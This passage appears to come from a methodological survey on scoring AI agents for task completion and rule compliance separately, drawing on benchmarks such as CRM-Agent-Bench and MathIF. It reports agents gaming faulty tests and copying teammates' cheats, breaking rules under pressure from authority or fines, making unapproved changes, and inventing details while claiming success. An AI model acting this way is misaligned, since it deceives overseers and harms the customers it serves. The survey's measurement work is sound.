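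The criterion they chose is also a problem for anyone who wants to measure compliance separately. A run counted as compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made missteps and corrected them along the way. On a literal reading, an agent that changed an eligible flight without asking the customer could pass. This makes the compliance label closer to a measure of task correctness, and it leaves out much of what procedural rules are for.

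As a remedy, Im proposes turning each clause of the policy into a predicate, a yes-or-no condition that a scorer can check against events in the run. The fare rule converts easily: the log must contain no flight change on a basic economy ticket. For the confirmation rule, a program can check that the agent listed the details and the customer replied before the change, but somebody still has to decide whether "I suppose so" is an explicit yes. Im suggests separating out such open questions and stating what it takes to settle them.

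Im did not build these predicates, so the remedy is untested. The check for a database change is somewhat encouraging because it caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a model. But it is a single crude condition, and it caught only 24 of the 53 runs in which the humans disagreed with the agent's decision about changing the database, mostly because it could not tell whether an expected change had the right content or timing. Separate predicates also make the constant-answer baseline harder to beat. If agents break a rule in 2% of runs, always answering "compliant" is right 98% of the time, so the share of violations caught is a more useful measure than accuracy.

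### How the faults combine

Caban argues that faults like these multiply. The model gives one validity figure to the tasks (*V*₁), one to the simulated customer (*V*₂) and one to the judge (*V*₃):

*V*total ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 of it remains, but someone who examined only the judge would assume 0.75. These losses are illustrative, but researchers have measured some of the underlying problems. Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates on τ-bench retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. In Caban's own survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation, 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters.

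The multiplication is exact if each stage adds independent noise to what it receives, in which case the final score would correlate at 0.42 with the construct. Real errors are seldom so independent. Caban warns that models from the same provider may share biases, which would make the true figure lower than the product. It could also be higher, if a strict judge happened to offset a customer who is too easy to please. Caban calls the model a heuristic, not a proved theorem, and could not estimate *V*₃ for any of the benchmarks examined.

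The 0.42 should therefore not serve as an estimate for any real benchmark. The argument is more useful as a reason to look for the weakest stage first. If a judge's verdicts are unrelated to the policy, better tasks and more realistic customers will not make the compliance score valid.

### A checklist before any correlations

Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 to make such checks systematic. According to Mohl's team, 10 criteria cover task validity, meaning that an agent can succeed only by using the target capability. Another 20 cover outcome validity, meaning that the scorer passes a run if and only if the agent has succeeded, and 13 cover reporting. Caban reports that Zhu's team found task validity flaws in 7 of 10 popular benchmarks and outcome validity flaws in 7. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline tasks. Such an agent breaks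 few rules, so its strict success rate could also look fairly good.

The list below draws on those criteria and adds checks for compliance scores:

1. Run one agent that does nothing and another that guesses, and publish their completion and compliance rates beside those of the real agents.
2. Make sure the prompt states every format, unit and level of precision that the scorer enforces, and that the harness does not contradict it.
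3. Rescore failed runs with a lenient reader and report how many change.
4. Keep reference answers and the scorer's files out of the agent's reach, and read at least 75 randomly chosen transcripts, including passing ones.
5. Have two people label compliance independently, rule by rule. Caban suggests a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for decisions about deployment.
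6. Compare the compliance scorer with those labels and with a constant "compliant", and report missed violations and false alarms for each rule.
7. Repeat the checks whenever the tasks, agents, harness or scorer change, since a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

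## Scoring completion and compliance separately in the same runs

Once a scorer has passed these checks, it can score each run separately for task completion and rule compliance. Both scores have to come from the same runs. If a benchmark measured completion on one set of tasks and compliance on another, nobody could tell whether an agent breaks rules on the tasks it completes or on those it fails.

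### One log, two sets of checks

The harness first records every action that changes something outside the conversation, along with its arguments, its place in the run and the tool's reply. Cao and colleagues sort an agent's actions into reads (looking something up), writes (changing the database) and messages to the user. The order of writes and messages shows whether the agent followed rules such as asking the user first. The agent's own account is not enough. In an example from *CRM-Agent-Bench*, an agent put a $15.50 checkout through twice, yet passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their order. Only a check of the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155, caught the error.

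One set of checks compares the outcome with the right result, and another checks the log against each rule. Mishra and colleagues pair each of 20 flight-booking rules with its own verifier, much like the predicates described earlier. Sixteen verifiers are ordinary programs, and the other four, including the one for explicit confirmation, at first relied partly on a language model. With both sets of checks, a run that changes a booking to the right flight without confirmation counts as complete but not compliant.

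The log should also separate attempts from effects. When a tool refuses a forbidden change, the agent has tried to break a rule but nothing has changed. *CRM-Agent-Bench* counts the attempt as a violation. *AutoOntologyBench* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark where agents organize technical knowledge and use it to solve tasks, counts only violations that took effect. Excluding runs with such violations lowered success rates by at most 0.4 points. This is weak evidence of obedience, because the exclusion could affect only two of the 16 groups of tasks and refused requests did not count. It makes sense to report both attempts and effects, because attempts reveal more about the agent itself, while effects also depend on its software.

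### Completion under Policy

Completion under Policy (CuP) is another name for the strict success rate, the share of runs that are both complete and compliant. The term comes from Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, a benchmark of 375 web tasks with 3,057 attached policies. Let *C* be 1 if run *t* reached the right result and 0 otherwise, and let *V* be the number of violations in that run. Over *T* runs,

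CuP = (1/*T*) Σₜ *C*ₜ × 1[*V*ₜ = 0]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the agent broke no rule and 0 if it broke any. The three agents that Levy and colleagues tested, all built on GPT-4o, completed 24.3% of tasks on average but had a CuP of only 15.0%. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved a violation. These figures give credit if any of three attempts succeeded. When the agents had to succeed and comply in all three, their scores fell to between 2% and 5%, so a published CuP needs to say how it treats repeated runs.

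CuP also depends on how many policies a task has. *ST-WebAgentBench* tasks have about eight policies each. An agent that follows each policy with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, would follow all eight in 0.95⁸ = 66% of runs. Levy and colleagues found that CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while completion hardly changed. They conclude that agents handle concurrent constraints badly, but CuP would also fall because agents have more chances to break a policy. Reporting a separate compliance rate for each policy avoids this problem.

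Publishing completion and compliance rates beside CuP shows whether the two are correlated for a given agent. If they were independent, CuP would equal the product of the two rates. For gpt-5.4 on the customer-service benchmark CXBench, that product was 14% but the actual CuP was 21%, so its successful runs were compliant much more often than its failed ones.

### Where runs fail on CRM-Agent-Bench

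*CRM-Agent-Bench*, which Salesforce researchers released in October 2026, applies the two sets of checks across 555 tasks in nine business areas, such as payments, travel and customer support. GPT-5 mini plays the customer. Each task has its own checks, which can cover required actions, their arguments and order, the content of replies, the final state of the records, and prohibitions. A run passes only if it meets all of its task's checks.

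Prohibitions appear in 165 of the tasks. They forbid the agent to call a certain tool, to use certain arguments (such as another customer's identifier) or to alter a protected record. Sixteen agents tried each of these tasks once, which gives 2,640 trials:

| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 1,764 | 66.8% |
| Kept every prohibition but failed another check | 644 | 24.4% |
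| Broke at least one prohibition | 232 | 8.8% |

Incomplete or incorrect work caused far more of the agents' failures than forbidden acts did. The agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of trials, and 644 of the 876 failures (73.5%) involved no forbidden act. Correcting those 644 trials without breaking any prohibitions would have raised the pass rate to 91.2%. Eliminating every forbidden act would have raised it to 75.6% at most, and probably less, because some of the other 232 failed trials may have failed other checks too.

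The 644 failures have different causes, so they don't by themselves show that task competence limits the score. The compliance rate covers only prohibitions, while rules about what an agent must do fall under required actions and their order. An agent that skips a mandatory check before a transfer has therefore disobeyed an instruction, but its run is still counted among the 644. The 644 also include runs where the agent was too cautious to make a change the rules allow. The harness contributes to the failures as well, because it offers the agent only one group of tools per turn. A classifier built on the tested model picks the group, and a wrong pick can leave the agent without the tool it needs.

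The agents passed 82.1% of trials on the 390 tasks without prohibitions, about 15 points more than on the 165 tasks with them. This gap can't be attributed to prohibitions alone, because the two groups of tasks differ in other ways. Customer support, by far the hardest area with an average pass rate of 56%, makes up 32% of the tasks with prohibitions but only 23% of all tasks. Measuring the effect of a prohibition would require running the same task with and without it.

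The benchmark keeps the result of each check, so a researcher could sort the 644 failures by whether the agent lacked the skill, skipped a procedure or was too cautious. Until someone does, the data support only the conclusion that these agents seldom do what a task forbids and lose most of their points for other reasons.

### Corrupt success

Cao and colleagues instead start with runs that a benchmark has already passed. They call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the right end state but violates procedure on the way. Their method multiplies the τ-bench verdict by the results of six yes-or-no checks, so one failed check turns a pass into a zero. The checks test whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's stated wishes, and answered the customer's questions. GPT-5 judged every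 run from the transcript, the policy and the reference solution. Each model attempted each task four times.

| Model | Retail success, before and after the checks | Retail passes lost | Airline success, before and after the checks | Airline passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 27% | 60% → 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 56% | 48% → 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 76% | 40% → 9% | 78% |

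On the airline tasks, the GPT-5 judge flagged 131 of roughly 296 passes as corrupt. The researchers read all 131 and confirmed about 95% of them. They read only the flagged runs, so they could not tell how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs as well as its competitors'.

On the airline tasks, actions that broke the policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Most of the others were false statements or claims that did not match what the agent had done. Mistral, for example, invented flight details and miscalculated refunds. An agent that gets a refund wrong has arguably failed at the task, so a researcher who wants to separate competence from compliance would have to assign each of the six checks to one or the other.

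Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally disqualifying, which can make a large difference to the results. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found procedural violations in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had earned a perfect reward on τ²-bench. But one of the rules forbids sending text and a tool call in the same message, and Claude broke it in 128 of 140 runs. An airline would care much more about unconfirmed purchases, and a single rate for "any violation" would not distinguish them from breaches of this message-format rule.

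### Adherence in failed runs

Corrupt success covers only runs that pass. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study by government AI institutes, suggests that failed runs can be more informative. It tested two unnamed open models, E and F, on hacking puzzles from the benchmarks Cybench and InterCode, with ten attempts at each. It also assessed task adherence, meaning how well the agent followed its instructions and behaved as expected.

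In successful runs, adherence was mostly above 85% for both models. In failed runs it ranged from 50% to 100% for Model E, depending on the benchmark and prompt, but only from about 20% to 45% for Model F. Scoring only the successful runs would have hidden most of this difference. It would also have discarded about nine-tenths of the Cybench data, since the models solved only about 10% and 8% of those attempts.

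These figures do not establish that Model E is more obedient. The definition of adherence includes completing the task, so successful runs were bound to score well. The evidence also included word clouds and transcript excerpts, and remarks such as "I am giving up" counted against Model F. With the standard prompt, Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, compared with less than 10% for Model E. But the harness supplied a tool for giving up, so using it may show a lack of persistence without breaking any rule. Model E's persistence was not always productive, since it used up its whole token allowance in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs. Checking the same logs rule by rule would separate persistence from compliance.

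### Agents that never reach the rule

An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition, so a high compliance rate may only reflect inactivity. *HarmonyGuard* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system for supervising web agents against an unsupervised agent. On three groups of policies from *ST-WebAgentBench*, the unsupervised agent complied 88% to 96% of the time, but its completion under policy (CuP) was only 3% to 7%.

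The same pattern appears in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest compliance rate of the 16 agents, at 95.2%, but ranked 14th overall and made the fewest tool calls, about two per task. Its compliance lead over Claude Opus 5 was only three tasks out of 165, so its first place may be luck, but it is still suspicious that one of the weakest agents matched the best on compliance. *CRM-Agent-Bench* notes that a run without a forbidden action does not always reflect a decision by the model to avoid it. The model may have done nothing at all, or the harness may never have offered the tool. Its audit found that every forbidden tool was available somewhere in the relevant business area, but not necessarily on the turn when the agent might have misused it.

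The remedy is to record exposure, meaning whether the agent reached a point where it could have broken the rule. Each rule then has three possible outcomes in a run: kept, broken or never reached. Here are two invented agents working under the confirmation rule:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that reached a booking change | 90 | 20 |
| Runs that changed the booking without asking | 9 | 8 |
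| Compliance over all runs | 91% | 92% |
| Compliance where the rule applied | 90% | 60% |

Agent D looks slightly better only if the scorer includes the 80 runs in which it never reached the point of making a change. The Risk Ratio that Levy and colleagues report does not correct for this, because it divides violations by the number of policies attached to the tasks, including those the agent never had a chance to break.

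Rules that require an action create the opposite bias, because a run that stalls early can count as a violation. This may have happened with the disclosures on CXBench. Marking the rule "never reached" also fixes this, provided the designers decide in advance what counts as reaching each rule.

*Ghost in the Context* (2026) handles inactivity differently. It reports safe task completion alongside violations, and gives no credit for completion when a model merely refuses or does nothing. Tasks where refusal is the correct result need separate treatment, because refusing completes them.

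### Comparing only the successful runs

Dividing CuP by the completion rate gives the share of completed tasks on which the agent kept every rule. This looks like a fair way to compare agents of different strength, but the results from Levy and colleagues show how it can mislead:

| Agent | Completion | CuP | Completed tasks with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
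| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

WebVoyager finished the fewest tasks and appears to be the most compliant. Levy and colleagues attribute this to how rarely it reached states where policies apply. The three agents also completed different tasks, and the tasks a weak agent completes are likely to be the easy ones, which often offer fewer chances to break rules.

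Two agents that comply equally often at each difficulty level can still have different compliance rates across all their successes if they complete different tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, and both follow every rule in 95% of their easy successes and 60% of their hard ones. The weaker agent completes 40 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, so 41 of its 45 successes (91%) are compliant. The stronger agent completes 40 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, so 62 of its 80 successes (78%) are compliant. The stronger agent's rate is lower only because it completes more hard tasks.

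The corrupt-success rates have the same weakness. On the airline tasks, 27% of GPT-5's roughly 120 passes and 38% of Kimi's roughly 96 were corrupt. As shares of all runs, corrupt successes were much closer, at 16% and 18%. But this comparison favors models that succeed less often, because they have fewer chances of a corrupt success. Compliance over all runs, which Cao and colleagues also report, is a better starting point. GPT-5's actions followed the policy in 84% of its airline runs, Kimi's in 77% and Mistral's in 36%. These rates still need the correction for exposure.

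To detect the selection problem, a researcher can recompute compliance on only the tasks that both agents completed. If the gap between their compliance rates shrinks, differences in which tasks each agent completed explain part of it. The shared tasks will often be few and easy, so this comparison should supplement the rates over all runs. It also fails if breaking a rule helps an agent finish, because rule-breaking will then be overrepresented in the successful runs, even on a single task. The researcher can address this by changing the rule and running the task again.

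### What a weighted composite hides

Some evaluators will want a single number, and the obvious choice is a weighted average:

Composite = *w* × completion + (1 − *w*) × compliance

If the rules are all prohibitions, an agent that does nothing scores 50% when the weights are equal. The weight can also change which agent ranks first. Agent A from the first example completed 60% of its runs and complied in all of them, while Agent B completed 95% and complied in 60%. With *w* = 0.5, Agent A leads 80% to 77.5%. With *w* = 0.6, Agent B leads 81% to 76%. The ranking flips at about *w* = 0.53, and the run data provide no basis for choosing a weight above or below that value.

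A composite score can also hide changes between versions of an agent. If a new version gains 10 points of completion and loses 10 points of compliance, its equally weighted score stays the same. Publishing both components reveals this change, and publishing the weight at which the ranking flips shows how much the choice of weight matters.

A buyer who needs one figure can replace the weight with dollar amounts. Suppose a completed booking is worth $5 and each run with a violation costs $2. Agent A is then worth $3.00 per run and Agent B $3.95. If a violation costs $20, Agent B loses $3.25 per run. The two agents are worth the same when a violation costs about $4.40, which an airline can compare with what it spends on complaints and refunds.

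CuP has no explicit weights, but it still trades completion against compliance, since a single violation cancels all credit for the result. To test whether completion and compliance are separate, researchers therefore need to correlate completion with compliance itself, not with CuP. Levy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between completion and CuP, which they interpret as weak alignment between success and safety. The correlation rose by as much as 0.15 when they dropped any one of the six groups of policies, and they took larger rises as a sign that a group mattered more. But CuP includes completion by construction, so dropping all the policies would make the two scores identical and the correlation 1. Some rise is therefore expected regardless of how the agents behave.

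## Changing the instruction while keeping the task the same

Comparing completion and compliance rates across agents does not explain why the two rise together or diverge. Suppose they correlate at 0.8 across twenty agents. One general ability could produce that correlation, but so could two separate abilities, if laboratories train both harder in their largest models. A researcher can avoid this problem with an experiment that runs the same agent on the same task twice and changes only the instruction. A difference in ability then can't explain a difference between the scores. This is harder to do with people, who remember their first attempt, but a language model can start the second run with no memory of the first.

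If rewording a rule lowers compliance but leaves completion unchanged, the two scores respond to different causes. This does not prove that compliance and competence are separate traits in agents. Finding two agents that complete tasks equally well but react very differently to the same change of instruction would be better evidence that they are.

### Asking for a wrong answer

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification of short texts and arithmetic word problems. The models answered each question under a standard instruction and under a contrary one, which asked for an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment or twice the right number. Each instruction had three wordings, and the published figures are averages over them.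 The tasks were single questions rather than agent runs, but the design is simple and can be applied to agents too.

Their main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR):

IFFR = (questions answered correctly under both instructions) / (questions answered correctly under the standard instruction)

Suppose a model gets eight of ten multiple-choice questions right under the standard instruction. When told to choose an incorrect option, it still chooses the right one for six of those eight, and also for one of the two it had got wrong. Its rate of failing to follow the instruction is 6/8, or 75%. This excludes the two questions it first got wrong; including them would give 7/10. A right answer on one of those two is poor evidence of disobedience, because the model may have thought that option was incorrect and chosen it to comply.

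This happened with the largest model on a set of social-media texts. When asked for the opposite sentiment, it gave the true one for 9.99% of texts, but its failure rate was only 2.74%. Roughly three-quarters of its apparent failures to follow the instruction were texts whose sentiment it had misclassified and then flipped as instructed.

| Model size | RACE-Middle accuracy | RACE-Middle failure rate | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment failure rate |
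|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.15% | 95.72% | 88.08% | 95.71% |
| 2B | 81.11% | 97.97% | 89.80% | 89.80% |
| 4B | 90.62% | 80.74% | 90.03% | 29.45% |
| 9B | 92.76% | 25.09% | 89.34% | 20.04% |
| 27B | 95.01% | 4.15% | 90.24% | 2.74% |

On RACE-Middle, a reading test for middle-school students, accuracy and instruction compliance both improved with model size, which a general ability could explain. The sentiment results are harder to explain that way, because accuracy barely changed while the failure rate fell from 96% to 3%.

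On MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, the trend reversed for the largest model. The compliance failure rate was 5.19% for the 9B model but 17.73% for the 27B model, even though the 27B model was the most competent, solving 97% of the problems under the standard instruction. The rates for the smallest models on this dataset are unreliable because the 0.8B model solved only about 16 problems per wording.

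Counting only the questions a model solved removes those it can't answer, but it also gives each model a different set. Compliance rates among successful runs have the same selection problem. The measure also counts only a return to the original answer as a failure, so a model that replies "25" when asked to double 12 has not failed. A model that picked options at random would have a failure rate of 25% on four-option questions, so the 9B model's 25.09% on RACE-Middle is no better than chance.

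Contrary instructions are also unusual, because few users want a wrong answer. They help define the correct result, so they are not constraints in the sense used so far. Deleting "return twice the answer", for example, changes which answer is correct. They also add a step, because the model must find the answer and then avoid or double it. Farajidizaji and Raina had turned off the models' reasoning mode, so some of the small models' failures may reflect a lack of skill at this extra step.

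Wording also mattered a lot. On sentences from financial news, the 9B model's failure rate averaged 57% across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so one wording must have worked almost every time and another only rarely.

### Adding a rule that the answer already followed

A gentler change is to add a constraint that should make no difference. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) first collected the tasks that each model solved without constraints. They then derived five constraints from the model's correct answer, one each for length, keywords, method, style and structure, and gave the model the task again with these attached. If the first answer had 20 sentences, for example, the new prompt might ask for at least 18. They checked 200 of the constraints by hand, and 195 matched the original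 answer.

Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of a model's solved tasks that it still solves after the constraints are added. It would be 100% if the constraints had no effect on competence, but none of the 21 models reached that. The table gives the losses for six of them, as a percentage of the tasks each had solved.

| Model | Math | Multi-step questions | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
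| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.3% | 15.0% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.2% | 16.8% | 15.3% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.2% | 22.6% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.1% | 19.9% | 35.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 16.4% | 49.2% | 23.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 10.1% | 33.5% | 61.8% | 35.1% |

In one of the stranger failures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

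These losses are a problem for any scheme that measures competence by completion and obedience separately by compliance. If a model solves a share *p* of tasks without constraints and has a SustainScore of *s*, its completion rate with constraints is *p* × *s*, ignoring tasks that it solves only when constrained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini both solved 77.1% of the coding tasks without constraints, and they scored similarly on IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following (93.5% and 90.9%). With the constraints, Claude would complete about 71% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 mini about 39%. A benchmark with constraints in every prompt would therefore show a 32-point gap in completion between two models that are equally good at the plain tasks.

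Compliance can stay high while task completion falls. Qi and colleagues gave eight models math problems with 1 to 16 required keywords. The models met more than 94% of the keyword constraints on average, but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. MOSAIC, which measured only compliance, could not have detected this kind of loss.

The effect of the constraints is probably smaller than the headline figures. As a control, the researchers paraphrased the math problems to make them as long as the constrained versions, without adding constraints. The six models in this test solved 92.6% to 97.9% of the paraphrased problems, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% of the constrained ones. Qi and colleagues call the loss from paraphrasing negligible, but for five of the six models it was about half or more of the total loss with constraints. Since the sample contains only problems that the model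 had already solved, any disturbance can only lower the score. The constraints themselves seem to have lowered math scores by about 3 to 8 points, and the other two subjects had no such control.

Some of the coding losses may also come from the scorer. One constraint required function or variable names to include the word "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash complied by renaming the function the task had asked for, and its solution failed although the logic was right. This is a format gate like those described earlier, and a lenient scorer would have credited the work. It would be better to measure completion with and without the rules, and to read the runs where the results differ.

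### Stronger reasoning and weaker adherence

Training can also change competence and compliance in opposite directions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a set of 420 math problems ranging from primary-school exercises to competition questions. Each problem has one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. They tested 23 models trained for reasoning. The most compliant, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems. Adding the constraints lowered the share of correct answers for 21 of the 23 models, in the worst case from 52.9% to 31.7%.

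The researchers tested the effect of training four base models further on math reasoning. Compliance fell most in Qwen2.5-7B. After training on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning (which rewards correct answers), its average accuracy on math benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 32.8%, but the share of MathIF problems on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.6%. The other three models lost at most 2.1 points of compliance, or nine problems out of 420, so the evidence for a general decline is fairly weak.

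Another experiment repeated the constraint at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the answer. With this reminder, Qwen3-32B followed every constraint on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning trades off against obedience, and that models which reason better often comply less. Their comparison across models does not support the second claim. Across the 23 models, the correlation between accuracy without constraints and the share of problems with every constraint kept is about +0.77, so the better problem-solvers were generally more compliant. The trade-off can still exist, because some models are better at both while extra reasoning training makes a given model more accurate but less compliant. Someone who saw only the correlation might expect that training to improve both.

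They also point out that few answers were both correct and compliant, and suggest that models sacrifice one goal for the other. But few answers would be both even if correctness and compliance were unrelated. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 32% of the constrained problems and kept every constraint on 17%, so if the two were independent, only about 5% of its answers would be both correct and compliant.

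Task difficulty also affects compliance. The models in MathIF followed constraints more often on the easiest problems than on harder ones. *ReasonIF* (2025), which applies constraints to the reasoning itself, found that adherence fell as tasks became harder. Even the best open model it tested complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces. A compliance rate measured on easy tasks may therefore overestimate compliance on hard ones, even when the constraints are identical.

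### Making an agent's rules less clear

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies how fully an agent's instructions describe the job. It adapts 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and scheduling a meeting, from two existing benchmarks. Each task has a fully specified version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Separate checks scored completion and compliance.

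| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Unclear constraints lowered compliance and unclear goals lowered completion, each with little effect on the other score. The two scores can therefore move separately on the same tasks. This is useful to know about the scorer, but it is less clear what we can learn about obedience from these figures.

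When constraints were missing, the scorer still enforced the rules the researchers had deleted. The scheduling task's instructions even told agents to use any "readiness or validation material" that seemed useful, although the scorer treated this material as off limits. An agent that opened it broke no stated rule, so the 4.7% measures how often agents happened to avoid the material and is not a compliance rate in the usual sense. The high compliance rate when goals were missing is also doubtful, because some agents stopped to ask what was wanted and never got a reply, so they had fewer chances to break a rule.

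The version with ambiguous constraints is more informative. In the scheduling task, the prompt still banned clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions presented the restricted files as part of the final submission, so agents had to judge whether the ban applied. Overall, completion fell by 4.7 points and compliance by 52.1. Multiplying the two rates (72.3% × 46.6%) gives 33.7%, which matches the observed strict success rate, so finishing the task and keeping the rules were unrelated across the pooled runs. However, these runs cover 20 combinations of model and harness, and opposite patterns within them could cancel out.

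The agents also differed in how they handled the ambiguity. DeepSeek's V4 Flash had a completion rate 5.0 points higher than GLM-5.3's on these tasks, but a strict success rate 12.7 points lower. Between two harnesses, Codex led NullClaw by 10.7 points on completion but trailed it by 5.4 on strict success. These comparisons come closer to showing separate traits, although the harness results mean the trait may belong partly to the software around the model.

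### Putting pressure on a clear rule

An experimenter can also keep the rule the same and give the agent a reason to break it. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned privacy laws and security standards into 847 checkable rules and generated 4,128 scenarios in which agents work with simulated databases, files and other software. The neutral version is a plain request for the work. The other versions may add an executive's authority, an urgent deadline, a personal appeal or vague wording. The last two columns below combine authority and urgency.

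| Model | Compliance, neutral request | Compliance, authority | Compliance, authority and urgency | Completion, authority and urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 40.2% | 35.2% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 62.1% | 38.5% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.2% | 78.5% | 45.6% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.3% | 30.1% | 19.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0% | 42.8% | 25.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 35.6% | 22.4% | 87.1% |

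Compliance here is the average share of applicable rules the agent followed, with serious rules weighted more heavily, so 35.2% does not mean that 35.2% of runs broke no rules. Zhao and colleagues state that performance without pressure was above 98% but give no completion rates by model. If that figure applies to completion, GPT-5 completed as many tasks under pressure as without it, while its compliance fell by 64 points. Llama 3.1 70B fell on both measures, with completion down about 11 points.

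The researchers designed the scenarios to make task success and compliance conflict, so an agent that refuses to skip a required check may have no way to finish. High completion therefore partly implies low compliance, and the results can't show how the two would relate in ordinary work. Some of the violations are also debatable. An executive cannot waive a privacy law but may well have the right to waive an internal security procedure, and an agent that accepts that waiver is following the higher-ranked party.

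The paper also proposes a summary measure, the Machiavellian Gap:

Gap = |(fall in compliance) − (fall in completion)|

Because the gap is an absolute value, an agent that follows every rule but abandons 60% of its tasks gets the same gap as one that keeps completing tasks but loses 60 points of compliance. A large gap is meant to identify the second kind of agent. Reporting the drop in task success and the drop in compliance separately distinguishes the two.

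The harness again made a large difference. Under combined pressure, GPT-4o completed 96.8% of tasks with 38.5% compliance in AutoGen, which divides work among several agents. In ReAct, a single-agent loop that alternates reasoning and action, it completed 88.5% with 72.1% compliance. The other two harnesses fell in between on both measures, and across all four, compliance fell as completion rose.

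Competence is almost irrelevant in a purchasing experiment by Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026). In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, they asked twelve models to choose a vendor for toner cartridges. State rules required an environmental certificate for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800 and had no certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models chose a certified vendor every time.

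The researchers then added to the prompt that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, but stayed at 100% for five other models. Picking a vendor from a list of five takes no more skill when the prompt mentions a fine, so inability is a poor explanation for the change. The models also reacted very differently to the same sentence, which is the kind of evidence that would support a separate compliance trait. However, the experiment used only one purchasing task, and choosing any vendor completes it, so there is no completion rate to compare.

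Okamoto and colleagues also tried softer wordings, and in one they told the agent that the rule was not mandatory. An agent that chooses an uncertified vendor under that wording breaks no instruction, so those results are better evidence about caution than about compliance.

### Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted

Other agents can also affect whether an agent follows instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that a correct program would always fail, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions banned agents from tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told them to report a task that they could not complete as specified.

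Agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that had the same rule in their instructions but shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An agent could learn how to cheat from a teammate's code, or could infer from it that cheating is allowed. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only the accompanying record. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the code's acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore mattered, but most agents still copied a cheat they knew an audit had penalized, which suggests that having a working method mattered too.

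One comparison involved no example code. When the prompt only explained that submissions passing the visible tests were accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such explanation. The first group worked alone and the second in teams, so the explanation was not the only difference between them. But agents working alone in the first experiment also rarely cheated, so the explanation probably caused most of the increase.

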